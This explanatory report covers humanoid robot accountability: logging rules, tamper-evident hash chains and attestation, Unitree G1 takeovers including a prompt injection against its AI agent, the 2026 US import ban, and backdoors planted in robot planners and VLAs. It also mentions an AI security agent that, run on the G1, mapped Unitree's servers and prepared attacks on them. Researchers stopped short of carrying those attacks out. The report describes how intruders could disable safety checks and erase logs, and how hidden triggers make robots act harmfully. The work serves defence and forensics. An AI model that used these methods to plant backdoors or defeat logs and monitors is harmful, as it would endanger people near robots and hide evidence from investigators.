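This robot entered the market before the deadline for the new AI requirements. If an identical robot entered the market in September 2028 and later had the same accident, its maker should also have AI logs, which it would have to keep for at least six months. If the injury was serious enough, the maker would probably also have to report it. The AI Act normally allows up to 15 days for such a report, and the new machinery rules are supposed to reflect this duty to report.

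### China and the United States

Chinese and American rules that apply to such an accident are mostly more general. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. This could cover the online service that a humanoid connects to, but the logs need not include the robot's safety decisions. Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, has promised only to monitor the technology.

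US federal law does not seem to have a general equivalent of the European version log, and an import ban on certain robots does not create such a requirement for other robots. American workplace rules require most employers with more than ten staff to log serious injuries and keep the log for five years. An investigator could use that log to find out when the humanoid broke the worker's arm, but would need the maker's cooperation or a legal order to find out which detector was running.

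## Proving that a log and an evaluator were not altered

The maker or owner of a robot usually controls its log, and after an accident either may want to change it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares the action log of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. Even if the crew is honest, a reader has only their word for what happened. A flight recorder is easier to trust because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Sokolov proposes combining both kinds of record for AI agents. The operator's signed log describes what the agent did and who authorised it, and protected hardware supplies evidence of which software was running at the time.

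The proposal covers AI agents in general and is harder to carry out on a robot. A robot's owner can unscrew its back panel and reach the hardware, which is harder to do with a server in a locked building. A humanoid may also contain several computers, and evidence about the one that runs the policy does not cover the one that stops the motors. Finally, a log entry can be intact and signed but wrong about what happened outside the computers, for example if it records "cup delivered" when the cup is on the floor.

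### A chain of fingerprints

In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each record's hash, or fingerprint, from the record itself and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256 for H, but a simpler rule shows how the check works. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 17, adds the new reading from the robot's touch sensor, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 1. The readings are 0, 640 and 0, as in the invented log of the woman's bruised wrist, and someone later changes the 640 to 0 to hide the contact.

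| Record | Original reading | Stored fingerprint | Reading after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 017 | 0 | 017 |
| 2 | 640 | 929 | 0 | 289 |
| 3 | 0 | 793 | 0 | 913 |

The check fails at record 2, where the stored fingerprint is 929 and the recalculated one is 289. If the editor replaces 929 with 289, the check fails at record 3. To hide the edit, they must recalculate every fingerprint that follows. Changing 640 to 1,640 would pass the check under the toy rule because the last three digits stay the same, but nobody knows a practical way to change a record without changing its SHA-256 fingerprint.

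*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) tested a hash chain on logs from 103 simulated runs of a Unitree G1 humanoid. In separate trials on each log, Li changed a record, deleted one from the middle, swapped two neighbours and duplicated one. The program detected all 412 alterations. The mathematics of hash chains more or less guarantees this, so the test mainly shows that the program works. The chain made the logs only 1.7 per cent larger, but the program is slow because it rechecks the whole chain before adding each record. Writing 500 records took 52 seconds. A humanoid that logs its joints 500 times a second would need a recorder that keeps the last hash instead of rechecking the chain.

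A record can contain an image's fingerprint instead of the image. The recorder can then delete old images to protect people's privacy without breaking the chain, and an investigator can still check any remaining image against its fingerprint.

### False, missing and deleted records

A hash chain protects false data just as well as true data. If a broken wire makes the touch sensor read 0 during a hard push, the chain preserves the 0. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) similarly notes that the security features of ROS 2, a widely used robot middleware, protect messages once they enter the communication system but do not verify that they match the robot's physical state. To detect the false 0, an investigator needs a second source, such as position data showing that the elbow lagged far behind its command.

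The chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that by default lets the agent continue if the recorder has an error. This is probably the right choice for a humanoid too, since a full disk should not make it stop moving on the stairs. But it means that records can be missing because of an error rather than tampering. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems of AI agents, requires the operator to publish a signed list in advance of what the system will record. If the list includes camera images and the log has none, an investigator knows that evidence is missing.

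The end of the log is the easiest part to remove. If someone deletes the last 20 records, the rest still form a valid chain, and Li's tests did not cover this kind of deletion. This gap is serious because staff often switch a robot off after an accident, which leaves the accident at the end of the log. Someone who controls the recorder can also rebuild the chain after editing the log. In the toy example, storing 289 and 913 makes the edited log consistent.

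### Leaving a fingerprint with an outsider

An outsider who received the fingerprint 793 before the edit could show that the log was changed, because the rebuilt log's last fingerprint is 913. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for protecting robots that run on language models, therefore signs the latest fingerprint at intervals or deposits it with a separate trusted service. The interval determines how much recent history somebody could rewrite. If the robot makes one deposit a minute and hits someone 40 seconds after a deposit, somebody has 20 seconds to alter the record of the impact before the next deposit. *AuthGuard-R* suggests a deposit after every privileged action in high-risk uses.

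A SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so even one deposit a second adds up to less than 3 megabytes a day. The fingerprint also reveals practically nothing about the images behind it, so a family could keep its recordings at home. If the robot loses its internet connection, everything recorded since the last deposit can be rewritten until the connection returns. An owner could unplug the router to allow such rewriting, although the missing deposits would show when it happened.

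Depositing the fingerprints with the maker protects the log from tampering by the owner, but not by the maker. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes that, for fleets of machines, the vendor, the software provider, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same fingerprint. Each machine also signs its messages so that investigators can tell where a command came from. The scheme assumes that nobody steals the signing keys and that the machines influence one another only through recorded messages. The second assumption fails when two humanoids carry a table together, because they also push each other through the table.

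### Signed software and attestation

A log is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it. One protection is to let the robot start only software that its maker has signed. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains how this works on Jetson Thor, a computer the company markets for humanoids. The maker creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and burns a fingerprint of the public one into the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset. When the robot starts, permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the first start-up programs, including the bootloader, which then checks the next stage using other keys.

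The robot's maker has to switch this protection on, and the chip's own check ends at the bootloader. Detector weights and thresholds may be stored as ordinary files, which need a separate check. A signature shows only who approved a program, so an old version with a known fault may still have a valid signature.

Attestation instead gives an outsider evidence of which software the robot loaded. In a common form, it works like this:

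1. The maker or an independent assessor fingerprints the approved software. These fingerprints are the reference values.
2. As the robot starts, each program fingerprints the next one before launching it and sends the result to a protected chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip combines it with the value already in a register, much as a hash chain does, so later programs cannot erase it.
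3. A verifier outside the robot sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the register values and the random number with a key that it keeps to itself.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the register values. It then reports the result to whoever relies on it, such as a hospital or an investigator.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. Sokolov also adds the hash of a logged outcome to the data the chip signs, which ties the log entry to the software that was running.

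Sokolov tested this with a program that imitates a TPM. The verifier accepted the unaltered system, detected a change in the model's fingerprint, and rejected both an old answer and a forged outcome. This shows that the procedure works, but it does not show how hard a real chip would be to fool. Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, put a real TPM on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The check delayed the robot's start by 314 milliseconds, which would hardly matter on a humanoid. But the attacks described in the paper target the network, so they do not test whether the check detects altered robot software.

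A start-up check becomes less useful the longer the robot runs, because someone with root access might change a detector's threshold in memory an hour later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that attestation must cover software while it runs. *AttestLLM* (2025) does this for language models on small devices by checking a few randomly chosen layers at regular intervals. If someone has altered one of a model's 32 layers and each check covers four, a single check has a one in eight chance of including the altered layer. Over 20 checks, the chance of including it at least once is about 93 per cent. If a check fails, the system resets the device, so a humanoid that relies on the same computer for balance would have to kneel first.

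Protected hardware can fail too. *Crossroads* (2026) cites attacks that forged attestations on such hardware in commercial use, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a defence against physical attacks on it. A dishonest owner has plenty of time alone with a robot to attempt a physical attack. Surve and colleagues list conductive meshes among the defences for humanoids. Tampering with the robot breaks the mesh, which leaves a trace of the attempt.

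### What to fingerprint in an evaluator

An evaluator consists of more than one file. To show that a robot ran a particular failure detector, its maker would have to fingerprint at least:

- the code, including the part that turns an alarm into a stop;
- the model weights;
- the thresholds and other settings, such as the distance that counts as dangerous;
- the calibration data, meaning the successful runs that determined the threshold, so that an assessor can recalculate it;
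- the data that scale the detector's inputs and outputs;
- the version of the policy for which engineers tuned the detector.

It is easy to overlook the scaling data. Many VLAs output numbers on a standard scale, and a separate file turns them into physical movements by the formula

movement = low + z × (high − low),

where z is the model's output and low and high come from the file. If z is 0.5 and the range is −2 to 2 centimetres, the hand stays where it is. With a range of −1 to 5 centimetres, the same output moves it 2 centimetres. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, replayed recorded movements in LIBERO, the simulated household tasks, after swapping in the scaling data from a related set of tasks. In one group of tasks, successes fell from 28 out of 28 to 2. The model's weights, and therefore their fingerprint, had not changed at all. A detector that scales its inputs could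 fail in the same way.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied attestation to an evaluator that checks a chatbot's answers. The evaluator runs in a protected part of a cloud computer, and the hardware fingerprints its code when it loads. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing this fingerprint and a hash of the question and answer. The user can compare the fingerprint with that of the published code. The researchers made ten one-line changes to the evaluator, and this comparison detected all of them. It would also detect the NAO's one-line reversal, even where the formal proof did not detect it.

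The protected environment made the chatbot and its evaluators 25 to 38 per cent slower. Each signed statement took another 98 milliseconds, about a fifth of the time between plans for a VLA that plans twice a second. A robot could instead sign the latest fingerprint of its hash chain once a minute, which would cover all the detector's scores since the last signature.

Such a proof shows which evaluator ran, but not whether it judged well. One of the evaluators that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content in their test, and attestation would still confirm that it had run correctly. They warn against advertising the method as proof of safety, and note that a dishonest developer can study the published evaluator and find ways to trick it. A dishonest robot maker could more easily publish the fingerprint of a bad evaluator as the approved one. Someone independent therefore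 has to test the approved version, and attestation then shows that the robot loaded that version.

### From a policy back to its training data

If an attested policy pushes people's hands away, investigators will want to know where it learned to do so. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system that records the training history of policies while a laboratory repeatedly collects data and retrains its robots. AI agents review each recorded attempt at a task and recommend whether to use it for training, and people check the doubtful cases. Before training starts, the system freezes a list of the chosen recordings and the hashes of their files. The record for the finished policy contains a hash of its weights, a hash of that list, the version of the training code and the name of the policy it was developed from.

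An investigator could use the weights' hash in the robot's log to find the matching policy record, then trace the training recordings and the reasons for accepting each one. If several recordings show an arm pushing past a person's hand, they are a good lead, which the investigator could test by retraining the policy without them.

The researchers used the system with three robots, including the Galbot G1, which has two arms on a wheeled base. The history added only 68 kilobytes to an average of about 73 megabytes of raw data per attempt, so storage space is not a good reason to leave it out. The automatic review let about four of the 194 attempts that experts had rejected into the training data. The experiments measured labour and the quality of the policies, but did not test whether the history would help after an accident.

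The hashes show that the files have not changed, provided someone outside the laboratory has a copy of the hashes. They do not prove that these recordings produced these weights. An investigator has to trust the laboratory on that or repeat the training, which may not give exactly the same result. The records may also not cover all of the training, because many laboratories start from a model that another company trained. *AI Identity* (2026) describes AuditableLLM, which adds an entry to a hash chain whenever someone updates a language model. That would record the laboratory's own updates, but not what the other company did before them.

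### What investigators can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigations of AI systems by what the investigator can obtain. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access covers logs, instructions and settings but not the model's internals, and black-box access covers only what the system visibly received and did. For a humanoid in a hospital, the maker would typically have white-box access, the hospital grey-box access at best, and a patient's lawyer perhaps only a video.

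Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. Its provider concludes with high confidence that the behaviour came from corrupted training examples. The firm that uses the assistant can partly reconstruct the events from its logs, with medium confidence. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly but not why, and the provider has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that investigators need a verifiable, dated link between a system's behaviour and the exact version that produced it. Attestation tied to a log could provide this link for a robot, but only if the maker had set it up before an accident.

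The framework also ranks evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of the processor's memory may vanish within a single request, logs last longer, and weights and training data last longest, but the most durable evidence usually stays with the developer. The ranking suggests collecting the contents of memory first. After an accident with a humanoid, however, staff should make the robot safe even if that means switching it off, so the log must already contain the detector's scores and the policy's inputs. The framework seems sensible, but it has not yet been tested on a body of real investigations.

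A robot also leaves physical evidence. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) class the ability to audit hardware and the disclosure of its condition as needs that digital AI does not have. A smeared lens or a worn joint may explain a movement that the software's fingerprints cannot. An ordinary repair can destroy this evidence, so an investigator should, for example, photograph the lens before anyone wipes it.

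## The Unitree G1 takeovers and the US import ban

In September 2025, security researchers published a way to take over several Unitree robots by Bluetooth, including the G1, which is probably the model that kicked the boy in Urumqi. Partly because of this disclosure, the United States later barred new models of foreign-made humanoids from its market. In August 2026, after the ban, another researcher took over a G1 through different flaws.

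### The Bluetooth flaw of 2025

The owner of a new Unitree robot connects it to Wi-Fi by sending it the network details over Bluetooth. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that the robot did not check these details properly, so an attacker could make it run commands with root access (a flaw called command injection). The robot accepted only encrypted messages, but every unit used the same keys, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could use them on all the others.

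IEEE Spectrum, in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), called this the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that it knew of. The flaw affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2. All four share the same firmware (the software built into a device), according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official record of the flaw. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2, and Makris said they ignored an attempt to warn them.

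The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre released only restarted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also hide a program in the start-up routine that sends out data and stops the owner from installing new firmware. If that works, an ordinary update would not remove the program. Both researchers also warned that an infected robot could automatically find and take over others within Bluetooth range.

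### A report every five minutes

Alias Robotics, a robot security company, took a G1 apart and monitored its network traffic. During ten minutes of recording on 9 September 2025, the robot sent a report to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025). Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes and contained the battery's state, the body's orientation, every joint's torque and temperature, and a list of the software services that were switched on. The researchers argue that sending this data to China without consent breaks European privacy law.

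It is less clear whether the robot also sent sound and pictures. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) lists audio and visual data among what it transmitted, but the paper with Makris and Finisterre says that their limited inspection could not confirm this. The five-minute reports cannot have contained video, because they add up to only 1.3 megabytes a day, about the size of one and a half uncompressed images of 640 by 480 pixels. However, the same paper gives a data rate of about 1.03 megabits per second to one of the servers, which would come to 11 gigabytes a day, more than 8,000 times as much. Either the robot reached this rate only in short bursts, or it was sending something that the researchers did not decode. A longer recording could probably settle the question.

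The reports also give Unitree a sparse record of its customers' robots that nobody can erase by hacking a robot. The record would rarely help after an accident, because a robot sends only one report every 300 seconds. A kick that takes 0.7 seconds has about a one in 430 chance of coinciding with a report.

Despite these findings, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rated the G1's security as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, partly because it encrypts its configuration files. This rating needs some caution because they credit the G1 in their comparison table with having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts their own finding about the shared keys. They also recommend AI security agents as a defence, and Alias Robotics develops one. When they ran this agent on the G1's computer, it mapped Unitree's servers and prepared attacks on them, which the researchers did not carry out.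 An intruder could similarly use a robot to reach other computers on a hospital's or factory's network.

An attacker who uses Bluetooth has to be near the robot. In December 2025 another team, Qu, Xu and Xiao, presented a remote attack in *Skynet Starter Kit*. A flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also gained root access through the AI agent in Unitree's robots by using prompt injection, which means giving the agent instructions that make it misbehave.

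### Two more ways in

Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and published two chains of flaws on 27 August 2026. Both gave root access to what Unitree calls the Locomotion PC, which, judging by its name, controls the robot's walking. Only the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists separately from the basic G1, is known to have the flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

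One attack chain works for an attacker who can reach the robot over a local network. The robot's chatbot did not properly check where uploaded files would be saved, a flaw called path traversal. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10.

The other chain started from Bluetooth and depended on two mistakes. Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking that the customer owned the robot. The robot's software also had a buffer overflow, meaning an oversized message could overwrite neighbouring memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

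| Published | Kind of flaw | Where the attacker must be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Shared keys, command injection | Within Bluetooth range | Root access |
| December 2025 | Flaw in the cloud service | Anywhere with internet access | Takeover of any connected G1 |
| August 2026 | Path traversal in the chatbot | On the robot's network | Root access |
| August 2026 | No ownership check in the cloud, buffer overflow in the robot | Within Bluetooth range | Root access, spread to a second G1 |

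By 2026 each robot seems to have had its own Bluetooth key, which is safer than using one set of keys for all of them. But the key's security depended on the cloud service that issued it.

### One intrusion, three losses

Someone with root access can replace the policy, switch off the evaluators and edit the log if all three are on the same computer. In the G1, a single master program supervises much of this software. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that it manages 26 services, including the ones that control motion, estimate the robot's posture and report its state.

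This undermines the usual reason for having several safeguards, which is that they rarely fail together. Suppose that on a given day the policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous movement, the evaluator has a 1 in 100 chance of missing it, and the log has a 1 in 100 chance of not storing it. If these failures are independent, a dangerous movement gets past the evaluator and leaves no record once in 10 million days. An intruder can cause all three failures at once. Even if this happens only once in 100,000 days, it is still 100 times as frequent as the three failures coinciding by chance.

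Suppose a humanoid in a hospital slows down when a person comes within 2.3 metres. An intruder changes this distance to 20 centimetres, and the robot walks into a patient. The intruder then restores the old value and deletes the log entries that recorded the change. Investigators find approved software, correct settings and nothing unusual in the log, and they may well blame the patient or the nurse in charge of the robot.

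A known security flaw makes even accurate logs less useful as evidence. If a log shows that the hospital's own staff changed the setting, the hospital can reply that a hacker could have written that entry, and the injured patient would have to prove otherwise. The EU's Machinery Regulation will require evidence of software changes, but an intruder with root access may be able to delete that evidence if it is stored on the compromised computer.

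Investigators then need evidence that the intruder could not alter, such as hashes of the log that the robot stored elsewhere before the attack, or a bystander's video. Signed software and attestation can make a changed program harder to hide. A separate safety controller can still stop the robot, as long as root access to the main computer does not also give the intruder control of that controller.

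### What Laflamme tested and what Laflamme predicted

Laflamme took over one G1 and used it to take over another in the same room. According to a list quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), an intruder could also spy through the cameras and microphones, replace the robot's AI models, and "disable collision detection and other safety checks". Laflamme warned that the robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) and could do serious damage if it ran into a child. Futurism gives its weight as 70 pounds.

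The warning about collision detection is a plausible prediction, because the intruder controls the computer that makes the robot walk. But motors often have their own limits, such as a maximum current, which root access to the main computer might not remove. A researcher could test how much protection remains by disabling the checks and letting the robot walk into a padded dummy that measures force.

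The test of spreading was also small, with only two robots. An attack can spread by itself only if a robot that another robot has taken over can take over a third, which a test with two robots cannot show. If this works and each takeover takes ten minutes, the number of infected robots could double every ten minutes. One infected G1 could then lead to 64 within an hour, provided all of them were within range and ran vulnerable software. Unitree has since changed its cloud service, which blocked the exact route that Laflamme demonstrated.

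### Unitree's two responses

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped answering in July, so they published the flaw in September. On 29 September, Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would soon send out updates. In the passage quoted by IEEE Spectrum, the company did not identify the flaws or the firmware versions, so owners could not tell from it whether their robots were safe. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, said that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real" and advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth.

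Unitree handled Laflamme's findings much better. Laflamme discovered the cloud flaw in May 2026, and between 1 July and 6 August the company added a check that the account belongs to the robot's owner. It also paid a $5,000 bounty, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth chain and $1,000 for the chatbot chain. Paganini reports that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

A fix in the cloud protects every robot at once, even if owners never install an update. But the buffer overflow and the Bluetooth connection that accepts messages from unpaired devices are both in the robot. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware version fixed either chain. Anyone whose account was linked to the robot, or who had obtained its key earlier, could still use the Bluetooth chain.

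The robot's owner could be among those able to change its log. A rental company whose robot has injured a child, for example, has a linked account and a motive to alter it. The new check keeps strangers out but does not prevent the company from tampering with the evidence.

### What the United States banned

On 28 July 2026, a month before Laflamme's disclosure, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the United States, and new equipment on this list cannot get it. A group of government agencies convened by the White House had decided the day before that the robots posed an unacceptable risk, and the law required the FCC to list them as a result.

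The FCC's public notice (2026) gives two grounds for the ban: dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security, and the robots' network connections put critical infrastructure at risk. The agencies feared that hostile actors could use the robots to watch Americans or could "remotely commandeer" the machines. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), their evidence included the Unitree exploit of September 2025, a flaw that opened the cameras and microphones of thousands of household robots to outsiders, and a possible backdoor in four-legged robots. Alias Robotics reports in *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate* that its findings had also reached Congress.

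The listing covers more than humanoids. It applies to robots that move over the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including their docking station, operate at a distance from a person, and have a sensor, a network connection and control software. This can include robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, but excludes drones, medical devices and fixed industrial arms.

The ban exempts robots that people already own, and shops may keep importing and selling models the FCC has already authorised, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). Purchases by the federal government are also unaffected. An American university could therefore still buy an authorised model with a known flaw, while the ban would block a safer successor from the same maker.

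The rules would have blocked security updates for authorised robots, because they prohibit changes to listed equipment. The FCC waived this prohibition on the same day for software updates that protect consumers, until at least 1 January 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the waiver does not cover hardware. If fixing a flaw requires a new chip, the maker would need separate permission to change the design.

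### Is origin a good test of security?

A robot counts as domestic if its maker manufactures it in the United States and American parts account for more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components. That threshold rises in 2029, to 75 per cent according to Sidley or 70 per cent according to K&L Gates. Suppose a humanoid made in the United States has components costing $10,000. With $6,600 of American parts it is domestic, even if its main computer and radio are Chinese, but with $6,000 of American parts and $4,000 of German motors it is foreign. Where the software was written does not affect the calculation.

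The FCC has restricted some parts separately. Six days before the robot listing, it voted to stop authorising new devices that contain processing components from companies on the Covered List. That rule would cover a chip from Huawei, but not one from an unlisted Chinese company.

The best argument for considering a robot's origin is that a government may be able to give its maker orders. Robert Little, a robotics adviser quoted in Demaitre (2026), *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*, thinks the administration went beyond banning individual companies because officials believe Beijing's power over Chinese firms makes any of them a potential risk. A technical inspection cannot remove this risk, because the maker holds the signing key and could send a harmful update with a valid signature after the robot has passed. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* adds that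 it is easier to act before foreign robots become as deeply embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment became in telephone networks.

But this argument applies only to some countries. The listing treats a robot from Germany or Japan the same as one from China, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that most people understand China to be the target. A narrower rule was possible. Sidley points out that the US rule on internet-connected cars applies only to cars with links to China or Russia.

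A robot's country of origin is also a poor guide to whether outsiders can break into it. The G1 takeovers relied on ordinary programming mistakes, which American engineers make too, and the people who exploited them had no help from Unitree or the Chinese government. IEEE Spectrum considers it likely that researchers will find similar flaws in other makers' robots. If Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues are right that the G1 is better protected than most, some of the robots that replace it could be easier to hack.

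American humanoids may look safer than they are because few people have been able to attack them. SecurityWeek cites estimates from the research firm Omdia that Unitree and its Chinese competitor AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable.

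The exemption process suggests that security was not the only aim. The maker of a foreign robot can ask the Department of War for a conditional approval, but must apply by 1 January 2028. It has to state how many people it will hire in the United States, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest, and then report its progress every quarter. These requirements do not make a robot harder to hack. Evan Beard, who runs the American robot maker Standard Bots, strongly supports the ban and says that foreign subsidies must not let other countries dominate robotics as they did solar power. His company stands to gain from having fewer competitors. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies.

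In June, lawmakers had proposed a different approach, the GUARD Act, which would require security agencies to begin reviewing humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries, according to The Washington Times (2026). Through a review, agencies can at least identify which robots use shared keys. The review would be more useful if it also covered American robots and required makers to fix serious flaws by a deadline. The government could reserve restrictions based on origin for places such as power stations and military bases, where a maker under foreign orders could do the most damage.

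### After the ban

The ban's effect on sales will take time to appear, because authorised models are still available. Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis told Demaitre that the short-term impact on Chinese humanoid makers would probably be limited, since most of them had not entered the US market. Global figures so far are consistent with this view, with Counterpoint counting more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of about 11,000 per quarter in the first half of the year. But only about two months of the third quarter came after the ban, and most of the robots would have gone to other countries anyway.

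The ban may affect American researchers sooner. Georg Stieler, who advises robotics companies, expects it to cut them off from future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. The FCC has also proposed reducing the number of foreign robots that may be imported for research and development from 4,000 to 40. If it adopts this limit, fewer independent security researchers in the United States will be able to examine new foreign models, including those that American companies and travellers encounter abroad.

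Stieler also points out that after years of restrictions on the Chinese drone maker DJI, the United States still has no competitive mass-market producer of consumer drones. The American company Skydio left that market in 2023. If the same happens with humanoids, American buyers may keep their old G1s for longer, and those robots will depend on Unitree's updates and on whether the FCC extends the waiver beyond 2028.

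## Hidden behaviours trained into a robot's model

A humanoid's model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. (Security researchers also use the word for a secret remote connection.) Without the trigger the robot works normally, so its maker may test it, sign its software and sell it without noticing anything. Replacing the approved software changes its fingerprint, but a fingerprint check cannot reveal tampering that happened before approval, because the approved fingerprint was taken from the tampered model.

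Researchers planted all the backdoors described below themselves, and none of them used a humanoid.

### A planner that reacts to one word

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University in the United States planted backdoors in planners that turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. They presented the work at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. In their set-up, a large language model on a central server serves many robots. Each robot has a small set of add-on parameters that adapts the model to its job, for example in a kitchen. Engineers tune these parameters on examples of requests and good plans.

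The attacker either supplies the tuning examples or carries out the tuning, but cannot alter the central model or the robot's hardware. Most of the examples are harmless. The rest pair a request containing a trigger with a harmful plan, so the planner learns both behaviours. After delivery, the attacker only has to get a trigger into an instruction.

The researchers tried this with seven open language models of up to 8 billion parameters, on household tasks from a simulator called VirtualHome. The harmful plan was to find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. When the request contained a trigger, the attack scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent. The score gives partial credit, so a plan that stops after picking up the knife scores two-thirds. Even at the lowest score, at least 92 per cent of the plans contained all three steps.

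Without a trigger, between 99.4 and 100 per cent of plans were free of harmful steps. The researchers also ran plans for six tasks in the simulator, using five of the models. On average, the tampered planners did slightly better than untampered ones, for example 70.7 against 68.8 per cent for Llama 2. Results on single tasks varied widely, with Llama 2's success falling from 91 to 70 per cent at reading a book and rising from 5 to 51 per cent at watching television. Since tuning can produce changes this large, a buyer could hardly treat a drop on one task as a sign of tampering.

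One planner can hold several backdoors. In one test, one trigger led to the knife plan and another to a plan to put a cat on a stove and switch the stove on. Each trigger succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time. In a planner with 20 triggers, the least reliable succeeded 98.1 per cent of the time.

### The toy knife and the press

The researchers also ran a harmful plan on a real robot, a UR5e arm with a gripper on a wheeled Segway base, in a controlled laboratory. The table held toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand. The robot was asked to serve an apple, and the request included a trigger word. It put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and moved it towards the hand.

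The test used only one robot, which was mobile and had one arm, and the paper gives no success rate for it. The seven models were language models. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, nevertheless presented the test as a warning about humanoids in the home and reported near-100 per cent success across "various robot models".

The experiment is still relevant to humanoids, which can use the same kind of planner. But the planner only outputs text such as "cut hand", and the rest of the robot must be able to locate a hand and carry out the cut. Backdoors in VLAs do not have this limitation, because VLAs output the movements themselves.

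### From plans to movements

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacked π0, the VLA that turns random numbers into a movement over several rounds. The tampering mainly affects the early rounds, which set the general direction. The hand sets off in slightly the wrong direction and closes beside the object, at a speed that looks normal. The triggers are everyday sights, such as an upside-down cup, an open drawer or a person in a plaid shirt.

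*TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker choose how the robot fails. The robot can close its gripper too early, grasp beside the object, or let go too early or in the wrong place. Each failure has its own trigger, a phrase at the start of the instruction that a polite or wordy user might say anyway.

The table gives the range of results across task groups. The FlowHijack results are for the subtle version of the attack, triggered by an object's state.

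| Attack | Model and setting | Normal success, untampered | Normal success, tampered | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowHijack | π0, LIBERO simulation | 85–99% | 83–99% | 64–100% |
| TrapVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO simulation | 95–98% | 92–99% | 87–99% |
| TrapVLA | π0.5, LIBERO simulation | 96–99% | 87–94% | 81–99% |
| TrapVLA | π0.5, real ROKAE arm | 97–100% | 93–100% | 93–100% |

The attack figures are not quite comparable because An and colleagues count every failed task as a success for the attacker, while Liu and colleagues use a stricter measure and count only failures of the kind the attacker chose. On the hardest group of tasks, An and colleagues' tampered model failed 17 per cent of the time even without the trigger, so some of the tasks in their 64 per cent figure would have failed anyway.

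Normal performance held up well, with the partial exception of π0.5, which lost between 4 and 9 percentage points in simulation. A careful buyer could measure that loss, but only by comparing the model with an untampered version. On the real arm, the biggest loss was one trial in 30. An and colleagues also tested their attack on a real Franka arm with ten desktop and kitchen tasks. They describe consistent failures when the trigger was present but give no percentages. In one case, a white bag in the background made the gripper miss an ink bottle.

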